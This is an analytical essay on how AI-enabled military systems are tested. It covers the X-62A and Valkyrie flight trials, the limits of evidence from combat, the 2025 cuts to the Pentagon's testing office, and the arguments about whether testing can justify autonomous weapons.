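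Josh Wallin, who wrote the CNAS study, said at its launch that when the AI moved from the simulator to the aircraft, test pilots kept switching it off because of the same novel behaviour that had excited its developers in simulation. This does not necessarily contradict DefenseScoop's statement, which covers only the dogfights. Pilots may have intervened on earlier flights, before the changes. Wallin did not say how often they intervened, and an intervention does not prove that the AI was about to do something dangerous, since a cautious pilot will also stop a manoeuvre that merely looks strange.

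Shield AI, one of the four teams, describes one such difference in detail. Before an agent could fly, the company expected it to win more than 90% of the fights it began on the attack and to die in fewer than 10% of those it began on the defensive. In early flights, pilots found that the AI closed in too aggressively for a gun shot. They suggested limiting its closing speed according to its distance from the target. Engineers added that limit to the training, and the company says precision and safety improved immediately. A few flights had revealed a problem that mattered to pilots and that the simulator had plainly missed. Shield AI does not give win rates from real flights to compare with its targets, so its account does not show how large the gap between simulation and flight was.

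*From Abstraction to Reality* (2025), which sets out DARPA's view of the problem, divides the gap between simulation and reality into perception, planning and control. It calls attempts to quantify the gap "still mostly notional". The X-62A flights are good evidence on control, since agents trained mostly in simulation flew a real fighter through hard manoeuvres. The evidence on planning is mixed, because the tactics needed changing. The flights provide little evidence on perception. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, points out that the X-62A lacked real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents. Those are the hard parts for the tank-hunting drone, which depends on its camera and faces an enemy with netting.

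The aircraft also made the experiment safer, because a safety system that engineers had proved in the 1990s monitored more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. In September 2024 researchers tried newer software on the X-62A that keeps the jet inside set limits whatever the pilot commands. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the software passed all 14 test points, including ones in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. This suggests that such software could let an AI pilot finish a strange manoeuvre that a safety pilot would otherwise stop, but a human flew the jet in these tests, so they do not show that an AI pilot fights well.

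Developers now also feed lessons from flight back into simulation. The Aviationist (2026) reported Lockheed Martin's statement that engineers tested updates to its missile-evasion AI within hours and sent them to the X-62A confident that the AI would perform as expected. Lockheed Martin is describing its own product, but testers could check such a claim by having engineers write down the simulator's prediction before each flight.

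### What other flight tests add

The AI software that flew the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an uncrewed jet, first went through nearly the whole chain of tests. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (2023), it had millions of hours in simulation, ten flights on the X-62A, trials on the Valkyrie's own hardware, and ground tests. On 25 July 2023 it flew the Valkyrie for three hours at Eglin and solved what the laboratory called a tactically relevant problem. The X-62A flights were especially useful because they let testers try the software in the air while a safety pilot could still take the controls.

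The Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* quotes Tucker Hamilton, then the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, as saying that the resulting skills would transfer immediately to other programmes. One three-hour flight is not enough evidence for that claim, and the laboratory's announcement did not compare performance in the air with performance in simulation. Eglin Air Force Base's *Valkyrie test missions advance AF human-machine teaming* describes later missions in which pilots of crewed fighters managed autonomous Valkyries in simulated combat.

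A smaller research project shows more of its working. van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026), in *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, built a small aircraft to hunt other drones with one camera. A neural network moves its control surfaces and throttle directly. The researchers trained the network in simulation, and they took trouble to make the simulated camera bad. They added random error to the target's position, delayed the picture, and had the camera lose the target for stretches at a time. They set the chance of detecting a target at distance d, in metres, as

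P = 0.05 + 0.95e^(−d/150)

which gives about 73% at 50 metres, 40% at 150 and 18% at 300. They also flew the airframe three times to measure how it behaved in the air before they simulated it.

The trained network then intercepted manoeuvring aircraft in real flight. This is better evidence on perception than the X-62A provides, because the interceptor had to find its target through a real camera. However, the target used the same airframe as the interceptor, whereas the researchers hope to stop delta-wing strike drones that fly at over 250 kilometres an hour. The network also did better than two conventional guidance methods under most conditions, but the researchers made that comparison only in simulation, so the flights do not show whether it would still do better in the air.

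These programmes support using simulation to prepare for live trials and choose between designs, but they do not yet let anyone predict a real success rate from a simulated one. For that, testers would have to run matched sets of simulated and live trials, which the F-35 simulator shows is possible. Both sets would need the same software version and starting conditions, and testers would have to publish, or at least keep, both results.

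### What combat use shows

Supporters of testing in service can also cite combat, which involves the adaptive enemies, tired operators and crowded radio spectrum that testers struggle to imitate. Drones have flown in Ukraine on a scale that no range could match, and CNAS mentions reports of basic autonomy guiding some of them. The United States also fought Iran in 2026, in Operation Epic Fury.

Testing in service rarely produces a complete record. Suppose a unit in Ukraine launches 200 drones at vehicles and has usable video from 120, of which 60 show hits. The success rate looks like 50%, but jamming may have cut the video from most of the other 80 drones. The true rate could be anywhere from 30%, if all 80 missed, to 70%, if all 80 hit. Publicity makes the record less reliable, because units have more reason to release videos of hits than of misses.

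Even a clear hit may leave the model's performance in doubt. The wreck lies in enemy territory, where nobody can check whether the "tank" was a decoy, and nobody logs the real tanks that the drone flew past. A person may also have steered the drone to its target. Van Hamersveld and colleagues call small quadcopter interceptors battle-proven, but say that people still steer most interceptors by hand in the last stage of the attack. The success of a hand-steered drone is evidence about its airframe and its pilot, but we can learn little from it about an AI that might replace the pilot.

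The same problem applies to Operation Epic Fury. A count of targets struck measures the scale of the American attack but not how often any model that helped choose the targets was right. To assess that, analysts would need the model's original suggestions (including those officers rejected), the targets it missed, and an independent finding of what was at each location when the weapon arrived. Widespread use does not prove that a model is accurate either. The Defense Science Board notes that troops may use a system they do not trust because they have no other option.

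An air-defence unit that fires an interceptor over its own country can often see on radar whether the incoming drone flew on, and can collect the wreckage. If the unit also logs its failed launches and notes who or what was steering, its combat records come closer to a proper test than those of a drone that disappears behind enemy lines. Combat records are more useful for finding faults than for estimating how often they occur. One verified strike on a bus is enough to show that a drone can mistake a bus for a tank, and testers can rebuild that scene and test every later update in it.

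## The case for faster fielding with less central testing

Some officials want weapons to reach units sooner, with fewer checks by the Pentagon's central staff, because combat exposes faults that testers miss. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has made this the department's policy. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). He was accepting a higher chance of buying something that does not work as promised in return for a lower chance that troops go into battle without equipment they need.

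### The argument for speed

Hegseth put the case most fully in an AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning a mismatch between what a model does and what its users want. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treats barriers in testing, data sharing and contracting as operational risks. Troops get no protection from a weapon that is still waiting for a test, and an enemy who changes his drones every week gains an advantage over an army that takes a year to approve one.

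An example with invented numbers shows when this argument holds. Suppose a new interceptor drone would save four lives a month in a war already under way, and a central test would take six months. The drone has a one-in-four chance of a serious fault that the test would catch. In service, the fault would lead to 60 deaths before anyone found and fixed it. If the drone is sound, fielding it immediately would save 24 lives over the six months. Weighted by probability, skipping the test would save 18 lives and lose 15, so a commander should not wait. If the test took only two months, skipping it would save six lives on average and still lose 15, so the test would be worth the delay. In peacetime, waiting would lose far fewer lives, unless a war started before the test ended.

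The argument therefore depends on how long central testing takes and how often it finds serious problems. Hegseth gave no figures for either in the strategy or in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), the May memo that cut the Pentagon's testing office.

The memo rests mainly on a different argument, that the office duplicated other people's work. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" there, and that these made it harder to get the best systems to troops quickly. The Pentagon said in a press release that the change would show greater trust in the services, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary who had also been the Pentagon's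 chief weapons buyer, partly agreed. He called the office valuable but burdensome, and said its scope had grown over the years and scaling it back might make some sense. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who wants combat units to have their own AI testers, told Air & Space Forces Magazine a month before the cuts that nobody in the world tests better than the American services. But he also said that the Pentagon was "not well postured yet" to test AI or other software that needs continuous updates.

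The central office's work overlaps with the services' own. Checking work always means repeating part of it, so overlap alone doesn't make the check wasteful. Greg Zacharias, the office's chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, said the office did work the services lacked the staff for, such as investigating new test technologies. It also helped them design a sample of test flights they could afford. Without the internal review, outsiders can't tell which functions Hegseth considered redundant.

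Supporters of faster fielding also argue that software improves through use. In the strategy, Hegseth called for "continuous field experimentation", in which operators try AI tools, report back within days and receive updates faster than the enemy can adapt. Field use can also reveal faults that trials miss. A fault that occurs once in 2,000 flights will probably not appear in a trial of 200, but a force that makes 500 drone flights a day will encounter it about every four days. The force learns from the fault only if someone notices and records it, and the fault may kill someone before that happens.

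Hegseth's choice of measures could make such faults easier to overlook. He ordered officials to track AI systems' deployment speed, usage and effect on missions, and to base future funding mainly on the last two. Officers may use a targeting model heavily because it is quick and easy, even if it is often wrong. Unless the measure of mission effect includes an independent check of the targets, that model could keep its funding while a slower and more accurate one loses it.

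### The orders behind the policy

In the memo of 27 May 2025, Hegseth reduced the testing office to 30 civilian posts, 15 military staff and no more than one senior executive. He gave officials seven days to send redundancy notices and end all contractor support. The office could ask for contractors again after 60 days, subject to review by the deputy secretary. He did not change the office's legal duties.

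The January 2026 strategy goes further on AI. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate, and told the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Emil Michael, to set up a Barrier Removal Board. The board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law. The law requires major weapons to undergo operational testing before full production, so the board cannot waive that. But the testing rules for autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09 are department policy, and Hegseth did not exempt the directive from the board's power or require the board to publish its waivers. Michael said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. His post also oversees how the department sets standards of risk and reliability for autonomous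 weapons.

Hegseth also ordered officials to get the latest commercial AI models to users within 30 days of public release. The order concerned general-purpose models, such as those that write text and operate other programs, and not the small model that recognises vehicles on a drone. But a general-purpose model can run inside an agent that recommends targets, where its errors matter in the same way. In May 2026 the department raised the number of companies allowed to supply such models to its most secret networks from one to eight (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*). If each company released a new model every two months, testers would have to clear four a month. Thirty days may be plenty for a model that summarises emails, but one that helps choose targets needs trials with its operators and with the other software it controls, and Hegseth set no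 longer period for such uses.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, covers the intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces. Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and told agencies to make the most advanced models widely available "without delay". He also ordered rigorous testing and gave the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods for review. Other officials had 90 days to draw up a computing resources plan, which was to include an AI test range if Congress funded it. Because the range is part of a plan for secure computing facilities, it may be a place for testing software rather than for flying drones.

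Kane and Chaudhry accept that the Pentagon needed to remove many of its old barriers, but object that Trump named no office to ensure that AI systems are reliable and directed no funding to the work. Their criticism is fair when it comes to running the tests, but the memorandum does assign the job of writing the test methods. They also attribute the one-month deadline for new models to the memorandum, but the deadline comes from Hegseth's strategy.

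They argue mainly that haste can slow adoption. If nobody has worked out where a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and work around it, so early delivery gains little. Kane and Chaudhry add that the department missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, although it had announced the launch of one of them, Agent Network, in June. The missed deadline suggests that removing rules was not enough to deliver working systems on time, but it does not show that better testing would have helped.

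### What happened to the testing office

The fullest account of the cuts is *Weapon Systems Testing*, published on 30 June 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO counted the testing office's authorised civilian posts, including vacant ones, just before the memo, just after it and again in January 2026.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
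|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

By January 2026 the office had regained 15 of the 59 posts it lost. Cyber assessment was nearly back to its old size, but land warfare had about a quarter of its former posts.

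Other published figures for the office's size before the cuts differ because they count different things. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports another GAO figure of 126 civilian posts, of which 106 were filled. Part of the gap between 126 and 89 may come from two directorates that the office abolished. One of them, which has no row in GAO's table, handled emerging technologies and so was probably the part most concerned with AI. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) cites a defence official's count of 82 civilians and 12 military staff. The initial cut to 30 civilians was therefore 63%, 66% or 76%, depending on whether the starting figure is 82, 89 or 126.

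The number of programmes that the office oversees also fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal 2025, according to GAO, after staying between 237 and 266 from fiscal 2021 to 2024. The staff cuts do not explain the whole drop. Some programmes had finished testing, some had merged with others and the Pentagon had cancelled some. The office decided that it no longer needed to oversee certain others.

Before the cuts there were about three programmes for every civilian post. There were almost six when staffing was lowest, and just under four when there were 45 posts. By this rough measure, each of the 45 posts had about 30% more work than before the cuts, even though the list of programmes was much shorter. The measure leaves out the contractors, who had done much of the technical analysis.

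Action officers, the staff who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they did not know. They mentioned a particular gap in electronic warfare expertise, which includes knowledge of jamming. This matters for AI-enabled weapons because an overseer who does not understand jamming may approve a trial in which the jammers barely affect the drone's radio, and the drone would then appear to cope with jamming when the trial had hardly tested it.

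Ending the contracts also left action officers without access to the central store of test results for about two months, because the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit research organisation, had managed it for the office. The officers also had fewer secure rooms for work on classified programmes. However, GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

Coverage was weakest in the programmes that the department most wants to speed up. The middle tier of acquisition, a route for prototyping and rapid fielding, skips many of the usual steps. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of about 110 such efforts, although Congress had given it 10.6 million dollars in fiscal 2024 to oversee more. Action officers feared that the services might choose this route to avoid operational and live-fire testing. GAO did not report that any service had done so, and even before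 the cuts the law did not explicitly require the office to oversee these programmes.

The counts of posts and programmes come from the office's own data, and the GAO auditors judged the staffing data reliable enough to use. The account of how the cuts affected the quality of oversight depends largely on interviews with action officers. They know the work best, but they had watched colleagues lose their jobs, so they might be inclined to see the results as bad.

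### Where 300 million dollars a year would come from

Hegseth wrote that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*, from CBS News, put the office's whole budget for fiscal 2025 at about $377 million, citing Pentagon budget documents. Air & Space Forces Magazine put it at $388.8 million, citing the government's spending website. A saving of $300 million would be 80% of the smaller figure and 77% of the larger, leaving the office with between $77 million and $89 million. Critics' statements that Hegseth cut the budget by nearly 80% appear to come from the same calculation. If so, they are based on his estimate rather than on what the office has since spent.

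Salaries can account for only a small part of the saving. Even if 96 abolished posts had each cost 250,000 dollars a year, the total would be 24 million. Most of the rest has to come from contracts with organisations such as IDA, so the office would save money mainly by buying less technical work. If the services pay for the same analysis themselves, the department as a whole will save less than Hegseth estimated. The posts the office has regained also reduce the saving.

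Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, Democrats on the two armed services committees, warned in October 2025 that the cuts put oversight of about 74.5 billion dollars of spending at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). One year's saving equals 0.4% of that sum, so the cut would lose money if weaker oversight led the department to waste more than an extra 0.4% of it. *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet*, from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, predicts that money spent on faulty weapons will far exceed the saving. That prediction is unproven, but it could easily be right because major weapons cost so much.

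In a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026) on 12 August, Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to say by 26 August who had produced the $300 million estimate and what analysis supported it.

### Who checks the services' work

Congress created the testing office in 1983 because it did not trust the services to judge their own weapons. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, describes two of the cases behind that decision. M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Army's Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed embarrassingly in tests. Congress added live-fire testing to the office's work in 1986, after unrealistic trials of the Bradley, an armoured troop carrier. Army officials had allegedly misled lawmakers about the vehicle, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports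 amid oversight concerns* (2026).

These cases count against the claim that service testing is enough, though they are all at least 40 years old and the services' test agencies have had time to improve. Supporters of the cuts can also point out that each agency is separate from the office buying the weapon, and that commanders have good reason to reject equipment that will fail. But the test agency and the buyers belong to the same service, whose leaders may have promised Congress that the weapon will work.

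William LaPlante, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer under President Biden, doubted that the Air Force's test agency always had enough influence to get a fault fixed. He said the central office had more influence because Congress and the press paid attention to its annual report. The reorganisation also removed the senior executives who had been the office's deputy directors. They had ranked roughly with two-star generals, according to Military Times, and the office gave their work to lower-ranking action officers on top of their existing jobs. A programme manager can more easily ignore a warning from someone several grades below the general in charge.

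In 2026 the office also took its past annual reports off its public website. Defense News reported that, according to an official, foreign adversaries could use AI tools to piece together American weaknesses from them. AI does make it easier to combine scattered details, so there is some reason to be careful about new reports. Removing old ones does much less for security, because they had been public for years and anyone could have kept copies. POGO found on 17 August that the files were still on the department's site and only the links were gone. It also published its own copies. Federal law requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version of its annual report.

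POGO also objects to how the office shortened its list. Between May and July 2025, the number of programmes due for oversight of operational testing fell from 251 to 152. GAO's count is broader because it includes other kinds of oversight. The XM7, the Army's first wholly new standard rifle since the M16 family, was among the programmes that lost this oversight. The office released the new list on the day of the Senate hearing for Amy Henninger, Trump's nominee to lead it. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* reports that Henninger promised at the hearing to review requests from Congress to add programmes, but did not promise to accept them all. The written submissions around the hearing supported earlier involvement in programmes, more digital tools and combining developmental with operational testing.

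Those changes could shorten tests without removing the independent check. In December 2025 GAO recommended similar ones, including involving testers when a programme first plans its purchases and testing repeatedly as the design develops. A tester who joins early can ask the designers to make the drone record what its camera sees, which is cheap at that stage and expensive once the drone is in production. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, agreed partly with five and rejected one. Warren and Norcross wrote in August 2026 that the Pentagon had not yet carried out any of them.

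The office's last two directors also want modernisation, according to their essay in War on the Rocks, a defence website. They support new digital tools but say the department needs experienced people to use them, and that it was dismissing many of its most experienced staff. One of them, Robert Behler, said at the time of the cuts that about 30 people could not do everything the law requires of the office. The annual report for 2024 alone was 498 pages long.

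### What nobody has measured

GAO concluded that the cuts had raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but it did not identify any faulty weapon that had reached troops because of the cuts. No one has measured whether the department has fielded more faulty weapons since May 2025.

The testing office's own reports would be a poor way to find out whether shrinking the office lets more faults through. Suppose 30 of 100 new weapons have a serious fault. A well-staffed office that finds 80% of the faults would report 24 and miss six, while a smaller office that finds half would report 15 and miss 15. Weapons would seem to have improved because fewer faults were reported, but the number reaching troops with a hidden fault would have risen from six to 15.

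A better study would track the serious faults that units find in weapons after fielding, and compare programmes that kept central oversight with those that lost it. It would have to account for the fact that some of the programmes the office dropped had already finished testing and should have fewer faults anyway. It would also take years, because some weapons on the 2025 list have not entered service and others may not see combat for a long time.

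Supporters of the cuts also have a gap in their evidence, because they have not shown how many days the office's reviews added to particular programmes or how many of those days the reorganisation removed. If the services' own trials caused most of the delay, a smaller central staff would do little to speed up delivery. It might even slow some programmes, because each action officer would have more test plans to review.

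### Congress and the Autonomous Warfare Command

Congress has resisted the cuts but has not undone them. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said soon after the memo that the cuts would reverse congressional policy. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the defence secretary to request enough money each year for the office to do its legal duties, including money for contracts with research centres such as IDA. Congress also asked for a report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, due within 60 days of a 2026 spending law, but the department had not delivered it as of May. GAO has since asked lawmakers to consider whether the law should require oversight of middle-tier programmes, and whether the department needs its own store of test data.

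In June 2026 the office was analysing its workforce and workload in response to questions from Congress. Warren and Norcross had still not received the analysis in August, and asked to be sent a copy once it was complete. It could be more useful than the arguments over percentages if it shows how many hours a proper review takes and which programmes are not getting one.

Meanwhile, the department is planning a new organisation that will need a great deal of testing. Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September to deal with a buying system that could not keep up with technology, according to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026). Each service will set up its own part of the command, according to an October report, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).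 A memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports deadlines for nominating a commander, creating careers in robotics and discussing powers to buy equipment, but mentions no test organisation. The memo is only one page long, so the planners may have left testing for later.

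If the services buy the command's drones, their existing agencies can run the operational tests. If the command buys drones itself, it will have to borrow a service's testers or form its own team. Testers who answer to the commander buying the drones would not be independent. The testing rules in Directive 3000.09 would apply in either case. The Pentagon's testing office could oversee the tests even if each purchase were too small to count automatically as a major programme, because its director can designate programmes as major. To oversee many cheap drones with frequent updates, the office would need more staff or would have to drop other programmes.

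Creating the command requires legislation, which could also specify who does its testing. The planners intend to discuss the command's powers with Congress by 31 December 2026. They wrote that if Congress does not pass legislation, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", which could leave him to choose the testers too.

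## The case that testing cannot justify some autonomous weapons

Opponents of some autonomous weapons argue that no amount of evidence could make those weapons fit to use. Advocates of test ranges, simulation and faster fielding all assume that enough evidence could, though they disagree about who should test AI-enabled weapons and when. One of the most influential opponents is the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* sets out its 2021 recommendation that states prohibit certain autonomous weapons and strictly regulate all others. The prohibition would cover weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC (2026) has since repeated the demand, citing the ban on blinding lasers as a case where states acted before a weapon was in wide use.

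The ICRC's concern starts with how autonomous weapons select targets. *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* explains that such a weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general "target profile", so the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the attack. A gunner can look at a vehicle and decide not to fire, but a commander who sends the vehicle-recognising drone to hunt for tanks knows only the search area, the time limit and the type of target, and has to rely on earlier tests for the rest.

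### Conditions that nobody listed

Testers can sample only the conditions they have thought of. Suppose they measure a failure rate f in those conditions, and a share u of real encounters falls outside them, where the drone fails at an unknown rate g. Its overall failure rate is then

(1 − u)f + ug

If f is 1% and u is 5%, the overall rate could be anywhere between about 1%, if the drone never fails in the unlisted conditions, and about 6%, if it always does. More flights in the listed conditions improve the estimate of f but provide no information about g. Testers don't know u either, since they would first need to know what they had left out. Recordings from service can provide some of this information, but by then the drone is already attacking people on the basis of the tests.

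Testers cannot predict a machine-learning model's output for pictures unlike any they tried. But once developers freeze a trained model, it will normally give the same output every time it receives the same picture. Some opponents therefore put the point too broadly. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called machine-learning algorithms "fundamentally unpredictable software", according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

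Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement by a coalition of campaign groups to government experts at the UN, makes the related claim that realistic simulations can indicate only how "simpler, deterministic" weapons will behave, and that more complex ones "could not reliably be tested in this way". The campaigners are right to worry about complexity, but determinism is not what makes a weapon easy to test. The drone's frozen model is deterministic and still hard to test, whereas testers can easily work out everything that a device releasing decoys at random moments might do.

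### An enemy who studies the weapon

The enemy can also raise u by finding out what confuses the drone and producing more of it. A red team can search for such weaknesses before fielding, but its time and budget are limited, while the enemy can keep experimenting on crashed drones for the rest of the war.

On its own, this argument would rule out many ordinary weapons. Pilots have long used flares to distract heat-seeking missiles, and armed forces still buy the missiles. But a missile that chases a flare will usually miss and fall, whereas a drone that cannot find tanks under netting keeps searching and may target a bus. An enemy might even park decoy tanks beside a school to cause such a mistake. The argument is therefore strong against weapons that keep looking for targets among civilians, but weak against weapons that fail harmlessly.

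### Systems that react to each other

Autonomous systems that pass every test individually can still fail when used together, and the number of combinations grows quickly as types of system are added. A force with ten types has 45 possible pairs and 120 possible groups of three. An update to one type affects nine of the pairs and 36 of the groups, so retesting them all soon becomes impractical.

Enemy systems are even harder to test against, because testers can't borrow them. For example, two autonomous patrol boats might be on either side of a disputed line when one turns sharply to avoid debris. The other could classify the turn as the start of an attack and move into a firing position, which the first could then classify as an attack. If each boat takes two seconds to respond, they could go through five rounds in 20 seconds, before an officer ashore had made sense of the first. Both boats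 might have performed perfectly against the simulated opponents their own sides used in testing. No test range could rule out such a clash, though this thought experiment doesn't show how likely one is.

### Legal judgments without a pass mark

Under international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, an attack is disproportionate if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, and the advantage can change within minutes. Destroying a bridge may bring a large advantage while an enemy column is approaching it and very little once the column has crossed.

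Testers can score a vehicle-recognition model against ground truth, because each vehicle either is a tank or isn't. They can score a system's proportionality assessments only against other people's judgments. For example, they could ask five military lawyers to assess 100 invented attacks and score the system on the cases where all five agree. If the lawyers agree on 60, the test would leave out the other 40, which are the hard cases where judgment matters most.

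Programmers could instead give the weapon a fixed limit on expected civilian deaths. A limit that stops some attacks constrains the weapon, and testers can check whether the software stays within it. Human Rights Watch (2024), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, wrote that recent efforts of this kind "have been inadequate and provide no constraint", which is too strong as a general claim. But testers cannot check whether the number is right. A limit of two deaths might permit far too much harm in an attack on one supply lorry, and forbid a lawful attack on a missile battery about to fire at a city.

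A commander can make this judgment before launch instead of leaving it to the machine. The weapon then only has to recognise the target and stay within its orders. But the commander's judgment holds only while the facts behind it remain true, and a drone that searches for hours may strike after they have changed.

### Anthropic's narrower claim

Some opponents would object even to an autonomous weapon that never made a mistake, and testing cannot answer that objection. Human Rights Watch's 2024 submission quotes Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, who argued that letting machines decide when to use force against people would "reduce those humans to objects". Stop Killer Robots also wants a ban on all autonomous weapons that target people, partly because biased systems would put already marginalised groups at greater risk. Testers can measure some kinds of bias,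 so evidence could weaken that reason for a ban, though the campaigners say that bias "cannot be eliminated".

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has made a more limited claim. In February 2026 it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and DW (2026) reported that military officials had threatened to use Cold War-era legislation to make it comply. Anthropic said that frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", which it defined as weapons that select and engage targets with no human involvement. It added that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and that the Pentagon had not accepted its offer of joint research to make the AI systems more reliable.

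TechCentral.ie reports that the government penalised Anthropic for refusing to allow two uses of its models, and quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explaining the refusal. He said that mass surveillance of Americans violates fundamental rights, and that using current models in autonomous weapons would endanger American troops and civilians. Better test results could answer the objection to weapons, but the objection to surveillance is a matter of principle. Anthropic's claim about weapons also concerns general-purpose models as they stood in early 2026. It is weak evidence about a small model that only recognises vehicles, and testers would have to check it again for each new general-purpose model.

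### Soldiers, limits and ship guns

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that human soldiers make mistakes too. Armies train and examine soldiers, but no army measures how often each one mistakes a bus for a troop carrier before sending them to war. This answers anyone who demands perfect prediction well. At a UN meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate went further and said that autonomous weapons can significantly reduce the harm that humanitarian law is meant to limit, according to the UN transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. That may be true of some weapons, but showing it would require trials in which people and machines attempt the same task, so the reply creates a need for more testing.

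A comparison between soldiers and autonomous weapons also has to account for mistakes that many machines make at once. Suppose 1,000 soldiers each have a 1% chance of mistaking a bus for a troop carrier. If their mistakes are independent, about ten will make that mistake. A thousand drones running the same model could have the same average error rate, yet all might misidentify one town's newly painted buses at the same time. Soldiers can also ask a question or refuse an order, and a court can try them.

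Limits on place, time and target are a stronger reply, because they reduce what testers have to cover. Suppose an average of one civilian vehicle a day enters each square kilometre of a battlefield. If a drone searches four square kilometres for 15 minutes, after the commander has checked that no civilians are there, a civilian vehicle would enter the search area about once in 24 missions. If a drone searches 1,600 square kilometres for three days, an average of 4,800 would enter per mission. The shorter search also leaves less time for the commander's judgment about proportionality to go out of date.

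The *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), proposes limits of this kind. They cover types of target, duration, area and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. The draft also calls on states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. Results from a test range are of little use in predicting how a weapon will behave if it changes those parameters during a mission.

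Limiting the area in which a weapon can attack does not help if nobody has checked who is inside it. The Asser Institute's *[Op-ed] "AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules"* (2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut, in Ukraine, about two years earlier, in which a swarm of ten drones killed at least two combatants. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI had identified the targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said. Yet Digi.no's *FN og Røde Kors advarer mot «drapsroboter»* (2026), a Norwegian news report from August, stated that nobody had confirmed that any weapon selects and attacks people without human involvement. Kokhanovskyy's account comes from the industry that makes such weapons, so it is weak evidence of how well they tell one person from another.

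Defenders also point out that navies long ago fielded automatic guns to shoot down incoming missiles, without the proof that critics now demand. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* accepts that some autonomous weapons have existed for years, but notes that their types, running time, area and surroundings have been limited. Those limits made the older evidence good enough. A ship's gun identifies targets by speed and course, using rules that engineers wrote and testers can read, and few civilian objects fly at a warship at missile speed. Weapons in narrow roles have still made errors, as when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen.

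The ship guns are therefore a good precedent for short searches of places a commander has just checked, but not for a drone that hunts for days where civilians live. The arguments from unlisted conditions and adaptive enemies still apply to that drone despite the replies. So does the legal argument, because nobody can judge the proportionality of attacks whose circumstances they cannot foresee. Strict limits only partly remove the danger of a clash between opposing autonomous systems, since two boats can start shooting within a minute and in a very small area. Neither conclusion supports a ban on every autonomous weapon, and the ICRC does not propose one.

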